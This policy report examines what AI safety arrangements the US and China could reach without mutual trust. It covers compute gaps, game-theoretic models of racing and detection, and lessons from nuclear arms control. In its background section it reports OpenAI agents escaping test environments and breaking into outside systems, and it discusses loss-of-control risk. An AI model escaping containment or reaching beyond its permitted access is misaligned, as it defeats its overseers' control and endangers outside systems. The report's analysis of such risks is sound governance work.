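# International AI safety governance without trust between major powers: what is feasible in the short term

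## Background: two rival powers and a shared risk

International AI safety governance is the effort by states to agree on rules, habits and common bodies that keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm across borders. It is difficult mostly because companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and each government regards the other as its main rival. Each has reason to want the other's AI to be safe but won't take the other's word that it is. The practical question is which arrangements could work between them in the short term without that trust.

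### The parties

Any agreement would bind the US and Chinese governments, but companies build the frontier models. In the United States, these are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. In China, they include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Chinese models trail American ones by several months or more, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months. Brookings attributes the gap to a shortage of capital and to US export controls on advanced chips. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

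The developers depend on chip makers. Nvidia is the leading American designer of AI chips, and Huawei is the leading Chinese one. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Factories in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips, which ties AI to the dispute over Taiwan, the one most likely to bring the United States and China to war.

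Other states have a stake in the outcome but much less influence over it. Many are already choosing suppliers and partners. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026.

The two governments describe the contest differently. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, contrasts the Trump administration, whose AI plan is subtitled "Winning the Race", with a Chinese leadership that treats AI more as a means to economic growth. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, go further and doubt that China is racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at all. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" differently, as its word for all AI. Their evidence is mostly public behaviour: Chinese leaders do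 not talk as if they were in such a race, and neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded early nuclear weapons work. Such evidence reveals little about any hidden programme, and they limit the claim to what China does "in public". It does suggest that the two countries could still avoid a race to superintelligence.

### What both governments have reason to fear

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. In 2026, OpenAI's agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their test environments and broke into outside systems (Parrack, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, 2026).

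Criminals or terrorists might also use frontier models to attack a power grid or develop a biological weapon. An epidemic that began in either country would soon reach the other.

The two powers could also escalate militarily by accident. Automated weapons and warning systems leave commanders less time to think in a crisis. Neither side can measure the other's AI well, so Rendall and colleagues warn that both might go to war believing they would win.

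The likelihood of these dangers is still disputed, especially for loss of control. The two governments can cooperate without settling that dispute, as long as each takes the dangers seriously enough to want the other to be careful. Werbach compares the situation to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow both wanted to prevent a misunderstanding from leading to a nuclear launch. He also notes that many dangerous uses of frontier AI have military or intelligence value. For example, an AI that finds unknown software flaws or persuades people to become informants is useful to the state that controls it, even though that state would feel threatened if a rival had it. He expects neither government to give up such tools. The two states therefore share a much stronger interest in preventing accidents and harm by third parties than in limiting what they deliberately do to each other.

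### How developers train and run a model

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. They are random when training starts. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next token (a word fragment) with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages reward the model for solving problems or answering well, but the underlying arithmetic is much the same.

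That arithmetic gives the field its unit of size. FLOP stands for floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and a common rule of thumb gives the total for the main stage of training:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the guess and about four more to work out the corrections. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text, to use round numbers, would therefore take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so one chip would need some 1,900 years. A data centre with 81,000 of them would need nine days at peak speed, but perhaps a month in practice, because chips in a training run are idle much of the time while data moves between them.

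Running the finished model, called inference, takes only about two operations per parameter for each token. But a popular service produces tokens for millions of people around the clock, so inference also fills whole data centres. "Compute" means both this computing work and the hardware that does it.

Training and inference can share the same buildings and often the same chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, says an AI data centre may run experiments, training and deployment. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia for inference, with no current plans to train models on them. A foreign observer who counted those chips would still not know whether DeepSeek had since decided to use them for training.

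Chips are nonetheless the easiest part of AI to count. A developer also needs data, skilled people and good algorithms, but an algorithm can be emailed and a finished model fits on a few hard drives. Chips are physical objects that only a handful of companies design, and in large numbers they need a great deal of power and cooling, which makes the largest sites hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the largest, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

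What AI models can do is harder to measure than the number of chips. Referring to these capabilities, Rendall and colleagues call AI a technology that "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Capability tests are imprecise and often miss what a model can do. An agreement that relies on counting chips can therefore measure the danger only approximately.

### The gap in computing capacity

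To compare different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI sets one unit equal to the peak performance of a single H100.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, applied this measure to Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They identified the cooling units on and around the buildings from satellite images, estimated how much power the computers inside could draw, and used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips the company had probably installed. They estimated that about 113,000 Huawei chips were in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is roughly 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is loose, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus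 2's capacity.

The gap between the largest sites also seems likely to widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about three quarters more than it has now. The record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. If that pace holds, the record in early 2028 will be more than four times today's.

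One site is a poor proxy for a country, though, and other comparisons give smaller ratios:

- Across all AI compute, Parrack puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1.
- Between one leading American developer and a Chinese counterpart, the same analysis finds a ratio of about 3.5 to 1. Because researchers cannot split their work perfectly among more chips, this might make research only about 1.9 times as fast.
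- Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that draws on the *South China Morning Post*, puts this remote capacity at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about a dozen times the capacity of Horinger.

The United States has nine times China's compute, but its models are only months ahead, partly because models can be copied. A developer can train its own model on the answers of a better one, a practice called distillation, and a spy who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. Parrack warns that China could wipe out much of the American lead overnight in this way, and treats compute as the advantage that lasts. On that view, the United States has room to run frontier research below full speed for the sake of safety. Anthropic is more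 hawkish and wants tighter controls on chips and distillation to lock in a commanding American lead by 2028. It argues that such a lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Anthropic sells frontier models and would profit from weaker Chinese competition, which is a reason to read its argument with some care, though not to dismiss it.

### What "without trust" and "short term" mean

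In this report, two governments lack trust when each assumes the other will cheat on an agreement if it would gain by cheating and could hide it. This assumption is weaker than expecting the other to cheat every time, because a government may keep a promise if breaking it would bring no advantage or if the other side would notice.

Relations in 2026 fit the description fairly well. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments set up a Super Intelligence Dialogue in September, but it met with suspicion from the start. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in AI talks to fear of falling behind, and expected more export controls to follow. Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of their May meeting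 and found that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it.

Much AI work could also go undetected. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without new information, such as from rules requiring suppliers to identify their customers.

In this report, "short term" means about two years, or roughly to the end of 2028, with present technology and present leaders. That excludes any scheme that depends on chips nobody yet makes or waits for friendlier governments. Two years is very little time for diplomacy, but it is long enough for the largest data centre to grow more than tenfold if its size doubles every seven months. An arrangement that takes two years to negotiate has to fit the AI of 2028, which negotiators can only guess at.

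### The ladder of arrangements

Rivals can cooperate on AI in ways that range from conversation to real restraint. The main difference is that each step toward restraint requires more verification, the process by which one party checks whether another keeps an agreement.

| Rung | What the two governments do | What each needs to check |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | Officials explain their policies and worries to each other | Almost nothing |
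| Warning | One government alerts the other to a serious AI event | That the message is genuine and roughly true |
| Declaring red lines | Both name uses or behaviours of AI that must never occur | Nothing in order to declare; signs of a violation afterwards |
| Exchanging safety methods | Experts share ways to test, control or secure AI | That a method works, and that sharing it gives no dangerous capability away |
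| Inspecting | Each opens agreed data centres to checks | Which chips are there and what they compute |
| Limiting | Both hold AI development below an agreed ceiling | All that inspection covers, and that no secret site exists |

The order is rough in places. A red line is easy to announce, but proving that a rival's military has never crossed it could be harder than inspecting a data centre. Governments also don't have to follow the order step by step. They can exchange safety methods before they agree on any red line, and they can run several arrangements at once. If these arrangements last and officials come to rely on them, they form a regime, which is a set of rules, habits and bodies through which states coordinate on one issue, with or without a treaty.

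## Why rivals can agree without trusting each other

Most of the arrangements on that ladder require a government to give something up on the understanding that its rival will do the same. A government that doesn't trust its rival can't simply accept that promise, so it has to work out whether the rival would gain by cheating and how soon it would detect any cheating. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps with both questions, but its answers are only as reliable as the assumptions about what each government wants.

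### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose the United States and China each choose between holding back, which means keeping to an agreed limit on AI development, and racing. Each cell in the table gives the American payoff first, then the Chinese payoff. The higher a government's payoff, the more it prefers that outcome.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
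| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this example, a country gets 5 if it races alone (T, for temptation), 3 if both hold back (R, for reward), 1 if both race (P, for punishment) and 0 if it holds back alone (S, for sucker). The United States does better by racing whatever China does, because it gets 5 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. The same is true for China. In this prisoner's dilemma, both therefore race and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. If the two play only once, a promise is worthless, because each government would want to break it even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

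T might be 2 rather than 5, because a government racing alone could lose control of what it builds. The United States would then still prefer to race if China races, but it would prefer to hold back if China holds back, since 3 is more than 2. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Joint restraint is now stable, because neither side gains by abandoning it. A joint race is also stable, so two governments that would both prefer restraint can end up racing because each doubts the other.

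In a stag hunt, the worse it is to be left behind, the more confident each side must be that the other will hold back. Let h be the American estimate of the chance that China holds back. Holding back is worth 3h on average and racing is worth 2h + (1 − h), so the United States should hold back if h is above one half. If being left behind were a disaster, with S at −5 instead of 0, h would have to exceed about 86%. Verification matters in a stag hunt mainly because it raises h.

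This ambiguity predates AI. In the security dilemma, each state arms for its own safety and so threatens the others. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this situation both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt.

### What decides which game it is

The chief fact is how likely each government thinks loss of control is, weighed against what it hopes to win. An online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simple version of the sum. Let the payoff be zero if nobody builds superintelligence, W for winning the race, and −C for a loss of control, which harms both sides equally. If a builder loses control with probability q, racing alone is worth (1 − q)W − qC. Joint restraint is better than that when

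q > W / (W + C)

If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the risk of catastrophe has to exceed 50% before the race becomes a stag hunt. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%. For a leader who thinks victory is three times as good as catastrophe is bad, it rises to 75%. People who agree on the risk can therefore still disagree about whether the race is a stag hunt, because they value victory differently.

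In that essay, restraint means that nobody builds at all. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the think tank RAND, consider a milder choice. They assume that one of two countries will certainly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most human cognitive work), and ask whether each should rush. If both take care, each has an even chance of being first. If only one rushes, the careful country's chance falls to x. The country that rushes therefore gains

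(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

where A is the value of coming first and B the value of coming second. Rushing also imposes a shared cost, such as a greater danger of catastrophe. If that cost is smaller than the gain, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is larger, careful development by both becomes stable. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, for instance, the gain is 2. So two further facts matter besides the danger: how much worse it is to come second, and how much speed a country really gains by cutting corners.

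Rivals may also both prefer a race to mutual restraint. Game theorists call this deadlock, and inspection doesn't help because neither side wants a deal. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for example, a player's payoff is 2.4 for racing alone, 2 if both race, 1 if both hold back and 0.6 for holding back alone. But the risk from unsafe play accumulates over the whole race. Players expect 59 points each if both are always safe, and 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster if both are always unsafe, so restraint is better for both once the total risk passes about 13%. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that cumulative shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

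Whether rivals race also depends on the size of the lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two unequal states and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Near parity, both race unless they put a very high weight on avoiding catastrophe. With a larger gap, for some parameter values, the leader is confident enough to pause but the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. This is uncomfortably close to the present situation, with China as the laggard, and is consistent with the experiment's main finding that falling behind drives unsafe development. But China's public behaviour so far does not look like that of a state gambling on superintelligence.

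Some of the academic case for the stag hunt depends on payoffs that researchers chose. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) arrives at a stag hunt by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, after arguing that cooperation and deterrence would each reduce the dangers. That is reasonable, but a sceptic could lower the value again. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes an argument that is harder to reject. People who want to race usually believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival has good reason to go to war to prevent it, and losing control of such a system would be ruinous. An official who assigns a higher value to winning the race must therefore also assign greater weight to the dangers of war and loss of control.

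The outcome ultimately depends on what the two governments believe, and the evidence on that is thin. President Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended. It would be imprudent to assume that both governments already see a stag hunt, so a sound agreement should hold even in a prisoner's dilemma.

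### How quickly cheating must come to light

It can hold, because the two governments face the choice again and again. Each can hold back for as long as the other does, and race for good once it discovers a breach. Suppose that a cheat escapes notice for L periods, and that each government gives the next period a weight of d, between 0 and 1, compared with the present one. The two options are then worth:

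- Keeping the deal: R / (1 − d)
- Cheating: [T × (1 − d^L) + P × d^L] / (1 − d)

The cheat gets T while hidden and P ever after. Keeping the deal is at least as good when

d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is one half. If d is 0.9 per quarter, detection may take about six and a half quarters. Other values change the answer a great deal:

| Situation | T | R | P | d per quarter | Longest delay that still deters |
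|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 6.6 quarters (20 months) |
| The future counts for less | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.9 quarters (under 6 months) |
| A head start is worth more | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.7 quarters (8 months) |
| Both of these changes | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 quarters (10 weeks) |
| A joint race is more dangerous | 5 | 3 | −3 | 0.9 | 13.2 quarters (over 3 years) |

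The weight d reflects both a government's patience and the chance that the contest is still open next quarter. A government that discounts the future by only 2% a quarter, but sees an 8% chance that someone will win the race in that time, has a d of about 0.9. If it puts that chance at 29%, d falls to about 0.7. Fast progress in AI therefore shortens the time available for detection, both because the future of the deal counts for less and because a cheat gains more from each quarter it stays hidden. A monitoring system that would have been quick enough in 2024 might be too slow in 2028, even if it still worked just as well.

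The formula makes the deal look better than it is because it assumes that punishment always follows discovery. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI would be a one-time event that ends the game, so a cheat who reached it before being discovered might never be punished. In their repeated version of the game, cooperation survives if joint restraint brings better returns along the way than a joint race, and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round. Once both sides expect AGI very soon, the threat of future punishment loses most of its deterrent effect.

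The condition also explains why the rungs of the ladder differ so much. A government gains little by breaking a promise to report AI accidents, so T is barely above R and slow detection is enough, but it might gain a great deal by secretly breaking a limit on frontier training. Negotiators can't do much about the pace of AI, but they can start with promises that governments would gain little by breaking.

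### The window between proof and exposure

Quick detection may require inspectors, who see more than they came to check. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use this problem to explain why states so often pay for arms races when a deal would leave both better off. They argue that fear of secret cheating is not a sufficient explanation, because a state can always prove its innocence by allowing inspections. But inspections also reveal weaknesses, targets and other secrets, which creates the transparency-security trade-off.

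In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other might monitor it. A deal has to meet two requirements:

- Inspection must make the detection of cheating likely enough to deter it. This sets a floor.
- Inspection must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. This sets a ceiling.

If the least inspection an agreement requires is below the most that both governments can accept, any level between the two will support an agreement. If it requires more than they can accept, no deal is possible, even if both would like one.

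Suppose there is a constant chance of catching a cheat each quarter, instead of a fixed delay. To deter cheating, that chance must be at least (1 − d)(T − R) / [d(R − P)]. With the starting payoffs, this minimum is 11% when d is 0.9 and 43% when d is 0.7. If inspections with more than a 30% chance of catching a cheat gave away too much, a deal would be possible only at the slower pace of AI progress (d = 0.9).

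Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection involved no trade-off, because it revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would exist however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would leave neither side weaker than it would be without a deal, and both would save the cost of an arms race, so their intentions would hardly matter. They find that states can do without inspectors when national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence) are good enough to reach the floor, as with warships. They support the theory with cases from the period between the world wars, the Cold War and Iraq, which together cover almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

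The trade-off is worst when a restricted technology resembles civilian goods and is closely tied to other secrets, and both are true of AI. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Military and civilian systems look almost the same, they argue, and an inspection thorough enough to tell them apart could expose algorithms, training data and military vulnerabilities.

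Inspections would also expose the two governments to different risks. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to do less harm to a country with a free press, where private firms run the sites. That describes the United States, but its firms also hold the algorithms and models that a rival would most like to steal. In May 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal raised roughly this objection to talks with China, telling Semafor he thought they would probably involve theft of intellectual property. China keeps more kinds of information secret, so any visit might reveal something its government wants to hide.

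Still, "dead zone" describes AI as a whole, and an agreement need not cover all of it. Several choices would widen the window:

- **Restrict something visible from outside.** Very large data centres are easier to find than software, so inspectors have less left to prove.
- **Ask narrow questions.** An inspector who learns only that a training run stayed below an agreed number of FLOP takes away much less than one who reads the code.
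- **Keep secrets elsewhere.** A declared data centre, which its owner has reported to the other party and opened to agreed checks, reveals less if it hosts no military work.
- **Mark military systems.** Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies could require distinct hardware or safety protocols for military AI, though they would first have to persuade armed forces to accept them.
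- **Prefer a ceiling to a ban.** Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of one hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a small violation changes less.

A government can want to displace its rival and still prefer that neither of them loses control of an AI system. An analysis in War on the Rocks also found that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as in calmer ones. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) therefore goes too far in arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* is less categorical, and rightly stresses that both sides must be open to a deal before its enforcement matters. This limits what the theory of inspection can explain.

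### Should the leader bargain at all?

The United States has a more basic choice between negotiating and trying to stay ahead. In their October 2026 paper on the "triple risk" of a race, Rendall and colleagues argue that trying to stay ahead would be a mistake, because the country might be overtaken, the race might lead to war, and humanity might lose control of AI altogether.

The risk of being overtaken is the weakest part of their case. They are right that at most one country can win, but a country that might lose the race can still have reason to enter if staying out means certain defeat. They also argue that a race would raise the risk of war by encouraging countries to automate nuclear decisions and making each side fear a sudden shift in power. They concede that neither government is likely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over a technology that many officials still regard as science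 fiction. The danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly improving itself.

Their argument about loss of control is stronger, because it concerns how racing affects safety work. A race leaves less time to solve the technical problems, draws money and people away from them, and encourages secrecy. It also lets the least cautious developer decide the outcome for everyone. One can accept this argument without believing that catastrophe is likely.

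The best-known argument for keeping the lead comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that a healthy lead gives a country "room to maneuver", letting it use some of that lead to work on safety when the most dangerous systems arrive, and negotiate from strength. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him dismissing a safety treaty because "breakout", a dash to a forbidden capability before the others can detect it and respond, would be too easy. The commentator Hunter Ash adds that nuclear deterrence is no guide, because a state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building superintelligence is the same act as using it, and the loser can't retaliate afterwards.

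Both describe a very high T and a short future. In the formula, these push the permitted delay towards zero, so a ban on superintelligence agreed at the last moment would be fragile. That isn't a reason for a leader to refuse every agreement. Exchanging accident warnings doesn't reduce its lead. A limit is also easier to enforce if it is agreed earlier, when a few months of hidden work are worth less, than if it is agreed at the last moment.

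Rendall and colleagues object to Aschenbrenner's plan because China might attack before the United States finished, an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home, and the plan needs a government willing to use its lead for safety. Theft can also quickly erase a lead in models. And it is hard to persuade a rival to accept a deal that preserves the other side's advantage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work that traces the Soviet rejection of the first American plan for international control of atomic energy to the suspicion that it would preserve the American advantage.

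Sarah Kreps defends speed for a different reason. In her essay in the RAND collection, she argues that the danger lies in the long, uncertain period before AGI, when neither side knows what the other has, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Her argument depends on transparency, but a race tends to destroy it.

Rendall and colleagues' advice to avoid provoking a race also has a weakness, since it relies heavily on China's public conduct. If China were racing in secret, American restraint would make the United States more likely to be overtaken. Their recommendation of more safety research, including unilateral research, largely avoids this problem because it doesn't require the United States to slow down.

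*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States resilient enough to withstand whatever a rival's AI did, instead of trying to win the race or slow it. Resilience would also make agreements easier to keep, because a country would gain less by cheating against a well-defended rival. If resilience lowered T from 5 to 4 in the starting case, an agreement could tolerate a detection time of 31 months instead of 20.

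## What arms control and nuclear regimes show

The United States and the Soviet Union signed most of their nuclear agreements without trusting each other, so their record is the best available evidence on how rivals keep promises. The sample is small and mostly from one pair of countries, but the agreements differed widely in what they limited and how the parties checked compliance. China has never joined an agreement to limit its strategic nuclear weapons, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Washington nonprofit NTI.

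| Agreement | What it ruled out | How the parties checked | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Sensors outside the other country | Yes, but testing moved underground |
| SALT I, 1972 | New launchers for long-range missiles, and most missile defences | Satellites | Largely, but both sides put more warheads on each missile |
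| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No formal checks | No, the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | Short-notice visits, and inspectors living beside one factory in each country | For about two decades; it ended in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | More than 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each | Satellites, data exchange and 18 inspections a year | Broadly, until it expired in 2026 |
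| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards | Diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons | Accounting, seals, cameras and inspections | Mostly at declared sites; they missed Iraq's hidden ones |

### Limits that each side could check from home

The United States and the Soviet Union spent five years trying to ban all nuclear tests. Tests in the open were fairly easy to detect from abroad, because aircraft could collect the radioactive debris and instruments could pick up the flash or the sound. Underground tests were harder to detect, because seismologists of the time could not always tell their tremors from small earthquakes. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union regarded such inspectors as spies.

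In December 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. The Americans lowered their minimum to seven, according to *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, an encyclopedia entry, so there was still no number that both sides would accept. By the following July, Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer. Kimball and Boese recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that he compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room and leave the bacon.

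The negotiators then left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspectors, and finished the treaty in ten days. But being able to detect violations was not enough by itself. Moscow had rejected a ban on atmospheric tests when Kennedy and the British prime minister proposed one in 1961. The Cuban missile crisis and public anger about fallout came between that rejection and the treaty.

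The treaty achieved its main aim and greatly reduced fallout, although France continued to test above ground until 1974 and China until 1980. But it barely slowed weapons development. Kennedy had won over his military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests, which continued for three decades. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty weakened public pressure for a full ban because it ended the most visible part of the arms race.

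An earlier, looser arrangement had lasted nearly three years before it collapsed. In late 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing under parallel declarations, with no inspections. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within the month. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, a record at the time. Governments can arrange a voluntary pause quickly, but any of them can prepare in secret to end it.

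SALT I, the product of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, applied the same approach to missiles. By 1972 the two governments could count silos and submarines by satellite, so they froze the number of launchers. Researchers had looked hard for limits that could be verified without access to the other side's territory, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a US State Department account. Each party also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide anything from them, which required little of either side and made the satellites more useful.

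Perry (1977), in *The Faces of Verification*, a study that the US government released in 2025, wrote that an agreement can do without verification if the parties trust each other, or if violations would be obvious or would not matter. Neither condition held for SALT I, so the United States and the Soviet Union created a Standing Consultative Commission to deal with ambiguous evidence. Its members met in private and could publish nothing unless both sides agreed. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told senators that this secrecy had allowed fairly candid exchanges (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, 1979).

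The commission could resolve real disputes. American analysts had noticed new Soviet silos that might have been illegal launchers. The Soviets said they were launch control centres, and Washington accepted this after watching them for several years. Moscow complained about shelters that hid American silos during building work, and the Americans made the shelters smaller. Critics were not satisfied, and the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* still listed the Soviet silos among alleged breaches. The disagreement was partly about the purpose of verification. The CIA's *SALT II* argued that verification should let a government protect the substance of a deal and its own security, which is a lower standard than catching every slight breach.

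The worst weakness of SALT I was that it froze the number of missile launchers without limiting how many warheads each missile could carry. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. The United States concentrated on fitting several warheads to each missile, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recounts, and the Soviet Union later did the same. Both could therefore respect the freeze while making their arsenals much more dangerous.

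### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went much further. The two countries agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by mid-1991 they had eliminated 2,692 of them. Inspectors watched the destruction and visited bases at short notice.

The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that remained legal. The first stages of the two looked very similar from outside, so visits alone were not enough. The negotiators let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the factory. They could stop any departing vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20, measure and X-ray its load, and open a few missile canisters each year, but they had no right to enter the workshops. Soviet inspectors did the same at a private company's rocket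 plant in Utah.

The inspections continued through the collapse of the Soviet Union and ended in 2001, after the full thirteen years that the treaty allowed. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Inspectors at Votkinsk would probably not have detected the missile even if they had still been there, because a different manufacturer made it elsewhere.

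The complete ban made the inspectors' work easier in one respect, because a single SS-20 found anywhere after 1991 would have proved a violation. Under a ceiling of 100, they would have had to count the missiles. This qualifies Coe and Vaynman's argument that a ceiling needs less monitoring than a ban.

### Testing the instruments before the treaty

Inspectors' instruments are of little use if the other side disputes the readings. In 1974 Washington and Moscow signed a treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, but the United States held off ratifying it because officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. Seismic waves pass more easily through the rock under the main Soviet test site than through the rock under Nevada, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger from abroad than an American one of the same size. This led some Americans to suspect cheating.

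The Americans preferred to measure explosions at close range, while Soviet scientists preferred seismometers. In the American method, a cable was lowered into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushed it from the bottom up. The speed at which the cable shortened gave the size of the explosion.

At a summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to try both methods. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each sent scientists and equipment to the other's test site, and together they measured one explosion in Nevada in August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, that September. In 1990 they signed new verification rules that used both methods, and the treaty took effect that December, sixteen years after they had signed it.

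The experiment took nine months from the summit to the second explosion. It required little trust because neither government had to accept a new limit and each controlled what the visitors saw. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite the experiment as a precedent and conclude that research on verifying AI agreements may be one of the more suitable areas for rivals to cooperate on.

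### New START, with inspections and without

New START took effect in 2011 and allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It was the first treaty under which inspectors counted the warheads on a missile directly, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Its predecessor, START I, had assigned a warhead count to each type of missile.

The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how the United States and Russia checked each other's nuclear forces under the treaty. Twice a year, they exchanged figures for their forces, and every missile carried a unique identifier. Up to ten times a year, inspectors arrived at a base at short notice, and the hosts told them how many re-entry vehicles (the cones that each hold one warhead) were on every missile there. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted. The hosts could cover the cones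 to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still easily see how many there were. Another eight inspections a year covered sites that held only undeployed equipment.

The rules also avoided questions that inspectors could not answer. Each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, because both countries normally kept bomber weapons in storage and an inspector would have found none on board.

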